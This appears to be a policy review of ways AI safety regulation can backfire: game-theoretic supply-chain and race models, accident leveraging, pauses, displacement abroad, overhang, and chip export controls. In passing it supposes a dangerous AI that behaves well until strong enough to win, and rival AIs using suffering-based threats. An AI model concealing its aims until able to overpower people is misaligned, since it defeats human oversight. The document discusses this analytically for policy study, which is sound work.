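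Cappelen and colleagues seem to accept this. The policies they say might follow from their argument include a ban on some kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware and moving effort away from some kinds of safety work. An argument against making AI safer can therefore support stricter laws. Someone persuaded by it might oppose a certificate that lets companies sell a powerful model but support a limit on how powerful models can be.

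A cap on AI capability has to be set at a level that people will accept. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of a proposal to build only AI no more capable than that of 2010. This would sacrifice so many benefits that many developers would probably ignore the cap.

A temporary halt can also postpone failure until AI is stronger. Suppose governments stop AI development for two years and there are no failures in that time, but an overhang lets developers make up all the lost progress as soon as the halt ends. In the example with a failure rate of 0.4, the expected harm at the first failure rises from 1.33 to 1.63. If progress instead resumes from where it stopped, the expected harm stays at 1.33 and the failure comes two years later. Even a pause followed by such a catch-up might be worthwhile, but only if governments used the two years to make later failures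 less likely or less harmful.

Rules that limit damage also avoid the problem of postponing failure until AI is stronger, as long as they don't encourage companies to build more dangerous systems. A law might keep powerful AI away from weapons and power grids, or require hospitals to be able to work without it. By the calculation above, rules that halved the number of failures and made each one more than a third less harmful would be worthwhile even if only the first failure counted.

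### Accidents that stop development

An accident that humanity survives could prevent later ones if it led people to stop building powerful AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider this one of the more plausible routes to a worldwide ban. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody sees any need to intervene, and by 2040 developers have a stronger AI that gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the city would have been lost, but people might have banned further development in time.

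This claim is more specific than the climbing argument because it gives a reason why an early failure would prevent later ones. It is also hard to reconcile with part of that argument. Holists who expect people to learn from failure might say that a mild accident would change nothing, while a severe one would end AI development for good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call that somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive reply.

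Only a particular kind of accident would lead to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen, and that a large enough one would leave nobody to pass a ban. AI must clearly have caused the accident, and there must be no easy technical fix, because companies and governments will be tempted to blame human error or a single faulty feature. The crash of the *Hindenburg* ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. No ban that followed an accident has yet lasted anywhere near the thousands of years that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have in mind.

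If only lives count, a very small increase in the chance of a ban would justify losing the city. Suppose the city has 200,000 people, the world has 8 billion, and without a ban there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2040. Letting the city be destroyed would then save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it raised the chance of an effective ban by 1 in 4,000. But a disaster might just as easily lower that chance by 1 in 4,000, for example by starting a war or by persuading armies that they need such weapons themselves. Nobody can estimate effects that small. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* argues more generally that people can't weigh such effects precisely enough to call a measure good or bad on average without making an arbitrary choice. If that is right, the possible effect on a ban can't justify withholding the safety technology, and the 200,000 lives are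 a good reason to use it.

Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely in order to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They think a useful accident may never happen, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they are calling for "accident leveraging", which means putting more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened, and not causing or allowing accidents. They accept that this could make accidents more likely, presumably because it would divert effort from prevention, but say that in this sense everyone always allows accidents, since nobody does the utmost to prevent them. That is a reasonable defence of moving some money from engineering to politics, but it wouldn't excuse someone who had the technology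 in 2030 and chose not to use it.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs. They argue that rapid automation could unite workers in many countries behind a ban, while gradual automation would let governments calm workers with small concessions. Labour protections and a basic income might therefore do harm by preventing the backlash that a ban would need. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are doubtful, because protests against machines have usually led only to delays, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that AI becomes harder to give up as an economy grows more dependent on it.

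*AI Survival Stories* applies accident leveraging to a choice between two kinds of regulation. Under a licensing system, a company has to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Under a liability system, it can release the model but has to pay for any harm. The paper suggests that people who hope an accident will lead to a ban may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent the accident. This seems a weak reason to choose it. A company that expects to pay for accidents will also try to prevent them, and no company could pay for an accident that killed 10,000 people.

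They also allow that a near-accident might lead to a ban. In their story, the city survives and nobody intervenes, but people might have intervened if they had known how close the city came to destruction. If a law required the company to report what its safety technology had stopped, people would learn of the danger and the city would still survive.

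## Weak standards that reduce developers' own safety effort

AI companies do some safety work without any law, because customers avoid unreliable products and accidents are expensive. A rule that leads companies to do less of this work can lower total safety, even if they all obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how this could happen when one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use.

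### The generalist and the specialist

Laufer and colleagues call the first company the generalist and the second the specialist. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a medical screening tool would be a specialist. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses the performance and safety of its model, or stays out.
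4. The specialist improves the model's performance, its safety or both, or stays out.

If either company stays out, both earn nothing. Otherwise each receives its share of the revenue and pays for its own work:

generalist's payoff = δ × revenue − cost of building the model

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × revenue − cost of improving it

Here δ is the generalist's share. Revenue rises in proportion to the performance and safety of the finished product. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each further step costs more than the last.

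The simplest version leaves out performance. If the generalist brings safety to level g and the specialist raises it to f, the payoffs are:

generalist: δrf − c₀g²

specialist: (1 − δ)rf − c₁(f − g)²

The constant r is the revenue per unit of safety, while c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which all three equal 1. Without regulation, the companies split the revenue equally. The generalist stops at a safety level of 0.25, because going further would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 and stops for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

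Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. If the equal split continued, the generalist could stop doing safety work altogether. The specialist would do all of it at a cost of 0.2401, which its revenue of 0.245 would just cover, and the generalist's payoff would rise to 0.245.

In the paper's full solution, the companies expect this and choose the revenue split that maximizes their total payoff. The generalist takes 87.75% of the revenue and brings safety to 0.245, and the specialist adds another 0.245 and breaks even. Final safety is 0.49 with either split, which is lower than without the rule.

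### How far safety can fall

A fall of 0.01 hardly matters, but a weaker minimum can do more harm. The formulas give the following results if the companies always split the revenue equally:

| Minimum for the specialist | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
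| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

Without a minimum, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist has done, so any safety work the generalist skips is missing from the finished product and reduces the generalist's revenue. With a minimum, the specialist has to make up any shortfall. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose more in revenue than it saved by letting safety fall that far. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but at about 2 the product becomes too expensive for anyone to build.

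Laufer and colleagues prove that this simple game always has a harmful range just below the unregulated level of safety if both companies receive some of the revenue. The range is wider when the generalist's share is larger. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game with both safety and performance, and found the same effect under three methods of bargaining. When they varied how the costs of safety and performance interact, a rule on the specialist alone led the generalist to spend only on performance and leave safety to the specialist. In another example, one generalist supplies three specialists in different fields. A minimum for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields and lowered total safety.

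### When stricter rules help both companies

In the same numerical case, if the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

Both gain because they were doing less safety work than would maximize their joint profit. Each paid the full cost of its work but received only half of the extra revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise once the generalist had kept its own. The law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. They also prove that minimums slightly above what each company already does would make both better off.

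A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would produce an equally safe product, as the table shows, but leave the specialist with no profit. Even a weak rule is harmless if it also covers the generalist. If the law required the generalist to reach 0.25, which the generalist already does, and the specialist to reach 0.49, the specialist would still find it profitable to go to 0.5.

These results assume that the specialist can make up for any safety work the generalist leaves out. In practice, a specialist may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from the model it adapts. If the regulator's test detected that ability, the specialist couldn't comply and wouldn't buy the model, so the generalist would have to deal with it, but neither company would have to if the test missed it. The analysis also assumes that customers pay more for any increase in safety, and it leaves out harm to everyone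 else.

### A similar model with no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a similar supply chain and finds that weak rules don't backfire. In this supply chain, one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

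In this model, a minimum below the level the agencies would choose anyway changes nothing. A higher minimum increases total safety, and the provider never invests less than it did before the rule. Auditing the provider may lead the agencies to cut their own safety work, but never by more than the provider adds, so total safety can't fall.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using stylised costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Their model does include bargaining, but the companies fix the revenue split before anyone does any work, so the generalist keeps its share even if it neglects safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, and an agency that has to do more safety work itself will pay less for the model. This difference in timing probably explains much of the disagreement. If so, weak rules are more likely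 to backfire when model makers have long contracts with fixed terms than when customers can renegotiate.

Tsoy's result assumes perfect enforcement and covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. Very strict rules could also make the provider leave the market.

### Safer technology and greater risks

In *The Backfiring Effect*, a weak rule lets one company leave safety work to another. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes a case of what economists call risk compensation, in which better safety work makes people willing to take bigger risks.

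The paper models two rival states racing to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each learns more about the technology over time. In every period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to each state, and losing the race is worth −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between them.

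An invented example shows how safety research can backfire. Suppose the powerful version of an AI system has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 5% chance. A cautious state chooses the weaker version. If research cuts the risk of the powerful version to 15%, the state may decide that the advantage is now worth the risk and switch, which triples the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. Further research would make the world safer than it was at the start only if it cut the powerful version's risk to below 5%.

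In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state ever deploys its most powerful version if the risk of doing so is above about 20%, but both deploy it at every stage of the race if the risk is below about 17%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon.

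Research that makes the technology safer is more likely to help when enmity is high, because desperate rivals would deploy the powerful version anyway. The main results also hold with more than two states, or when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. But they depend on the states being free to choose the powerful version and knowing how risky it is.

The model has no regulator, but it suggests which rules could have this effect. A standard that allowed a dangerous system to be used once it was somewhat safer might do harm, while a ban on the system until it was very safe would not. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers have held back from using for fear of terrible mistakes. A moderate improvement in reliability might persuade governments to use them while the risk was still large.

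Their model also predicts that a capable state that has fallen behind will gamble if enmity is high. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done, not only on their own tolerance for risk. However, they had far less at stake than a government or an AI company would.

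### Races in which caution has a price

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which companies copy whatever has worked for others. A safe company pays for precautions and develops at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and develops faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it.

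Suppose unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the race is short, so the prize matters much more than earnings along the way. Two unsafe companies finish sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a disaster. On average, the unsafe pair does better if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which is true when the risk of disaster is below 33%.

Two safe companies split the prize equally, as do two unsafe ones, but an unsafe company gets all of it against a safe rival. Unsafe companies also get the prize sooner. Because of these advantages, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78%.

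| Chance that an unsafe company suffers a disaster | Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour that would pay best if all adopted it | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

The middle range is wider when there are more competitors. But if the race is long and companies depend mainly on what they earn during it, safe behaviour spreads more easily, and under some conditions companies are more cautious than is good for them as a group. In those cases, reducing the monitoring of unsafe behaviour would raise their average payoff.

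Han and colleagues use "harmful" differently from *The Backfiring Effect*. Enforcing safety in the top row makes development safer, but they count it as harmful because it lowers the companies' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in their model only because a company hit by disaster loses only its winnings. They also consider disasters that harm the other racers, but not harm to the public. If every disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, the top row would end at a risk of about 3% instead of 33%. The model therefore supports leaving low-risk products alone, but it is a poor argument against rules on systems that might kill everyone.

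Governments often don't know how risky a new technology is, and two later papers look for rules that work without that knowledge. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when safe companies can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct, or reward other safe companies by speeding them up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the company that takes it. Punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do in the middle range of risk, but if it slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also discourages risk-taking where the risk is low. Rewards don't have that drawback. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and suggest strong sanctions for products already known to be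 dangerous, such as new aircraft.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting companies choose whether to sign a binding promise to act safely. Rivals or an outside institution punish companies that sign and then break the promise, but not companies that never signed. In the simulations, this produces more safe behaviour than punishment alone when the risk is moderate, and it doesn't hold companies back when the risk is low. But leaving non-signers free is much less attractive if their disasters would mostly harm other people.

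Most models of this kind assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, argues that AI development needn't follow that pattern and that the models neglect its social context. Companies might agree on shared safety tests, look for faults in each other's systems or distribute extraordinary profits more widely. A company that gains less by finishing first has less reason to skip precautions.

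### Safety staff who work on the wrong problem

All these models treat safety as a single quantity, but a real law has to specify what companies should test. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells a story about a safety engineer working under an outdated law. Her company's new AI model is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads, and the law forbids its release until the company fixes this. Congress passed the law before anyone had invented the technique that worries the engineer, so the official tests don't cover it. Her manager tells her to work only on getting approval or lose her job.

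1a3orn expects real cases to be far more widespread than the story suggests and only somewhat harder to notice. One comparison is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Another reason for pessimism is that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as people working on it, so any list of tests a legislature writes will probably leave out something important.

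The story is less clear about what would have happened without the law. The engineer has already spent two months investigating the model, and a colleague has spent one, without finding anything dangerous. Her manager's boss has been losing patience for weeks. Without the law, the company might have let her continue, but it might have released the model straight away. In that case, the law didn't displace any useful safety work, and the delay gave the company more time to discover a problem.

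Whether required tests displace better work also depends on how companies staff them. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers and a new law takes up the time of three. If the company hires three more, its other safety work is unaffected. If it doesn't, the law makes its products less safe if the required tests prevent less harm than the three engineers' other work would have. The same law could also protect safety work, because a company that had planned to cut its safety team to two would have to keep at least three.

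The formal models can't show how often any of this happens, because none of them uses data on what AI companies spend, but they do suggest what to measure. If Laufer and colleagues are right, safety spending at the companies that build AI models should fall after a weak rule is imposed on the companies that adapt them. In 1a3orn's story, by contrast, total safety spending could stay the same or even rise while less of it goes to dangers that the law doesn't mention.

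Both problems are easier to avoid if a law covers the company that builds the model and doesn't prescribe a fixed list of tests. It could require the company to identify the most serious dangers itself and publish how it plans to deal with them, as California's SB 53 does for large developers. A company might then choose dangers that are easy to handle, but outsiders could at least see what it had left out.

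## Rules that bind only some developers

A government can order companies in its territory to run tests, publish results or stop work, but it has little power over companies elsewhere. Every national AI law therefore does not bind some foreign developers, and many laws also exempt some developers at home. Developers outside the law may then take over the work it was supposed to make safer.

### When work moves elsewhere

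1a3orn's *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a story about an American ban in which AI development recovers within four years in countries that care less about safety. The ban is worse than useless in the story because American safety researchers spend those years on weak systems and learn almost nothing that applies to the stronger ones that follow, and because the United States can't press India or Australia to join while it needs both as allies against China. 1a3orn offers the story as an example of what could happen when fear drives policy, not as a forecast.

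In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose describes how work could escape a pause that covered only some Western countries. Illegal laboratories could operate inside those countries and rent computing power abroad. Researchers could work remotely for foreign companies. Other governments might promote AI in the hope of getting ahead. Companies could also exploit the law's definition of a forbidden model, for example by training one that has fewer parameters than the limit but uses them more efficiently.

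A rule that displaces work in this way can still do good overall, if the safety it adds to the work that stays is greater than the danger it adds to the work that moves. The added danger is the amount of work that moves multiplied by how much more dangerous each unit of it becomes.

Suppose a country has 100 AI projects, each of which adds 10 units of risk. A new law cuts this to 8 for every project that stays, but a project that moves abroad adds 20. If ten projects move, total risk falls from 1,000 to 920. If 17 or more move, total risk is higher than it would be without the law, and at twenty it reaches 1,040. If projects abroad added only 12 units each, half of them could leave before the law increased total risk. If they added 10, the law would never increase it, however many left. These invented figures leave out any effect on who wins a race, which could make displacement more harmful.

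The right comparison is between how careful a project is abroad and how careful the same project would have been at home without the law. Belrose expects the least safety-conscious researchers to leave first. If so, comparing average care in the two countries would exaggerate the effect of moving, because those researchers would have been careless at home too.

Displacement can also happen between companies in one country. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, observes that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. If enforcement is weak, the pause mainly slows the developers its supporters would prefer to see in the lead.

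### What happened with carbon

Climate policy offers better data on displacement than AI does. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for most rich countries but none for developing ones. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007 in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012). Countries that accepted limits cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, didn't change. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. This suggests the treaty moved emissions to other countries without reducing them. But China's exports were booming in the same years for other reasons, so the treaty's own effect is hard to isolate.

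Other estimates of displacement are much lower. In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014), Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of 25 studies, most of them simulations. On average, for every 100 tonnes that a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere rose by 14 tonnes. A charge on the carbon in imports lowered this to 6 tonnes.

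A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a climate rule helps as long as less than 100% of the emissions it prevents at home are displaced abroad. But AI projects abroad may be more dangerous than those they replace. If 14% of the AI development a rule prevented at home were displaced abroad, the rule would do net harm only if the work abroad were more than seven times as dangerous. If displacement were close to 100%, as in the Kyoto study, the rule would do net harm even if the work abroad were only slightly more dangerous.

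AI could be closer to either figure. Researchers and computer code cross borders more easily than cement works do, but large data centres take years to build. The AI equivalent of the charge on imports is to apply the same rules to any product sold in the country. The EU's AI Act does this, so a company that moves to Australia still has to comply if it wants European customers. This works less well against a government that wants AI for its army and doesn't need customers.

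### Pauses that spare some developers

Domestic exemptions can have a similar effect. In a story by 1a3orn, defence contractors get computing power more easily than safety researchers do. One character explains that a coalition with incompatible aims created the regulator, which therefore has procedures instead of a goal. 1a3orn compares the favouritism to American environmental law, which exempts some oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

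A selective pause might barely slow AI. If the exempt developers own 90% of the advanced chips, the pause can stop at most 10% of the work. It may stop even less, because companies that have to pause can rent their idle chips to those that don't. Independent researchers also lose the means to check what the exempt developers are building. The pause is then worse than none, even without counting the power it gives the exempt developers.

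The result could be different if the exempt group were small and careful. A few developers might agree on precautions more easily than dozens could, and regulators would have fewer places to inspect. A character in 1a3orn's fiction makes this argument sarcastically, after three companies have taken over most of the economy.

In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Rudi C cited the history of nuclear technology as evidence that governments would exempt themselves. Another commenter asked how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI, since the companies had already attracted governments' attention. He argued that keeping governments from building AI requires a law that forbids them to. Kokotajlo preferred some more complicated proposals to a pause, but he thought a simple pause had the advantage of being harder for companies to bend in their favour.

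### Overhang

Belrose also argues that a pause would create a dangerous overhang, because most proposals don't stop engineers from improving chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, because people would have little time to notice a fault and correct it. With gradual progress, they could use well-tested systems to help align slightly stronger ones.

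Ending the pause in stages would help, but Belrose expects the process to be rushed, because political pressure to lift the restrictions would grow as countries that had never paused caught up.

The overhang argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against a six-month one, because chips improve more during a longer pause. At the rate Belrose uses, they would improve by about 15% in six months and 32% in a year. Developers might also stockpile unused chips during a pause, but a law could limit that by restricting purchases.

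AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear precedents. The closest was the land speed record, which jumped after an interruption, but the faster progress didn't last, and few people work on that technology. The US Navy's growth between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but AI Impacts notes that the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and that a navy's size depends more on international tensions than on technology. One reader of AI Impacts objected that the comparison may not apply to AI. The reader argued that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so a halt leaves nothing to catch up with, but AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

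Overhang and displacement also partly offset each other, so a critic can't count the full harm of both work moving abroad and an overhang there. An overhang builds up worldwide only if nobody uses the better chips. If developers in other countries carry on, they will use the chips as they become available, leaving less unused computing power when the pause ends. Belrose assumes that AI would keep improving outside the pause, somewhat more slowly than before.

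The benefit of a pause depends on what researchers can do in the meantime. Belrose points out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on, and argues that much of their theoretical work led nowhere. A pause would confine them to old models. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" as one answer. Governments or companies would wait until AI was almost dangerous, when researchers would have the most useful systems to study, and then stop development for as long as they could without losing their lead. If a rival were two years behind, the pause could last just under two years. But nobody may know when AI is almost dangerous or how far behind the rival is.

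### More time for rivals

A pause may also increase the number of groups able to build AGI. While the leaders wait, others can study published research, build data centres and secure electricity. Several groups might then be ready to train an AGI at about the same time.

People who want to reduce s-risks have a particular reason to worry about this. Rival AIs with incompatible goals might threaten to create suffering to win concessions from each other, and carry out some of the threats. If each pair of rivals had an independent 1% chance of such a conflict, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three AIs and about 14% with six, which form 15 pairs. The real chance might rise less steeply, since AIs might find ways to bargain, and a pause would give people time to study how to make bargaining more likely.

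Supporters of a global moratorium reply that a pause isn't real if other groups catch up during it. They want a worldwide taboo on AGI research as strong as the one on eugenics, so that governments could easily stop the few people who broke it. Critics answer that other groups could still build power stations and data centres during the moratorium and be ready when it ended. The supporters would end it only after a global agreement to accept the remaining risk. That would prevent a sudden race if the agreement also covered who could build AGI and when, whereas a moratorium that simply expired would leave more rivals than before.

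Enforcement could also cause conflict. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, and Belrose fears that a country with strong public support for a pause might go to war with a country that refused to join it.

People disagree about how likely a global moratorium is. Belrose asked supporters of a stop-gap pause whether it would be worse than no pause if it never became global. In replies reported in *Pause For Thought*, the policy researcher David Manheim points to successful bans on human cloning and on gases that destroy the ozone layer. He also thinks there would be more nuclear states without arms treaties. But few governments lost much by giving up cloning, whereas AI could bring them great wealth and military power.

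### The controls on chips

Export controls on advanced chips are the main attempt to limit AI development in countries that don't share the rules. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in data centres outside China. This is displacement in a narrow sense, because the companies switched from a way of getting access to chips that the law covered to one that it didn't.

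A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one customer's work between several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,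 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses.

Even this rule leaves gaps, because it applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use. It also formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it wouldn't enforce, including controls on certain model weights.

The reported delays are large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training computing power and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are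 under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

These are expectations about a rule that was only about a week old. At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times reports that this had already helped to delay the next flagship model from another Chinese company, Z.AI. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the rule and how much to the better prevention of distillation. Z.AI also released a smaller model in November, and says its new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Restrictions on chips may push developers towards methods that need fewer of them.

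### How far behind are the developers outside?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how soon AI development outside a country's rules could matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

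| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed after the release of its weights. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions weren't available to developers. Developers may prepare their models for the public tests, deliberately or not, which would make the gap look too small. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

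A gap of a few months weakens the case for a long one-sided pause. If the United States stopped for a year while Moonshot continued at its recent pace, the leading models might well come from companies that hadn't paused. A surgical pause based on Raschka's figure could last only about three months. However, Moonshot might not keep up its pace without a leader to follow. If Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models through distillation, an American pause would slow them too, and they would take longer to overtake than the gap suggests.

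The gap also doesn't show whether chip controls have worked. Chinese developers are still close behind after four years of controls, but they might have been ahead without them. The models compared predate any effect of the November rule. The controls don't show how many researchers or companies would leave the United States under a strict domestic law, because they restrict foreign developers, not American ones. But they do suggest that a government limiting AI at home could reduce the harm from displacement by also denying chips to developers abroad, which would leave less capacity for the work to move to.

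The break-even condition depends on both ability and care, but Raschka's figures measure only ability. There is some evidence that Moonshot cares at least somewhat about safety. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. That makes the difference in care smaller than 1a3orn's story assumes, at least for cyberattacks. But users can retrain an open model to restore that ability, and Moonshot can't withdraw the model if they do.

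### Does restricting AI make society more fragile?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that such controls would do harm even if they worked. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and worry more about people misusing it than about AI escaping control. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

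Their main objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks depend on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it almost everywhere. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also limit the deep access that safety research needs to a few companies, and draw attention away from defences that would still work after someone had stolen or leaked a model.

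Reliance on one model can make failures simultaneous without making them more common. Suppose any model has a 2% chance each year of a serious flaw. Each hospital's own risk is 2% whether all hospitals use one model or are split among five. But the chance that every hospital fails in the same year is 2% with one model and about three in a billion with five independent models. Simultaneous failures are much worse than separate ones because no hospital can take another's patients. A government that restricts AI could reduce this danger by making sure that several independent models remain available.

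In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest measure but say that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to produce, and they see no equivalent for AI. Moonshot's expectations suggest that chips are at least a partial equivalent. But a single discovery that made training much cheaper could end the delay, and a society that had relied on the delay would be unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay for defences that help against any attacker, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

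Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the answer depends on what kind of technology AI becomes. Keeping AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence. They think spreading it widely is safer against more ordinary dangers, and that no compromise can fully satisfy both concerns. Their argument is strongest against restrictions that replace defences. They agree that restricting the most advanced systems may help in the short run, and even a three-month delay could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair weaknesses those systems had found.

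## Whether a weak law leads to a stronger one

A law that doesn't cover some developers, or requires too little of the rest, does limited harm if a better one soon replaces it. The weak law may itself make that replacement more or less likely, and people disagree about which.

Some fear that a weak law will breed complacency. It may satisfy voters, let politicians move on to other subjects, and use up effort that campaigners could have put into a strong law. If it also prevents or conceals small accidents, it removes scares that might have led to better rules. Others see a weak law as a step toward a stronger one, because it creates an office with trained staff, exposes problems, and gets legislators used to the idea that AI companies must be accountable.

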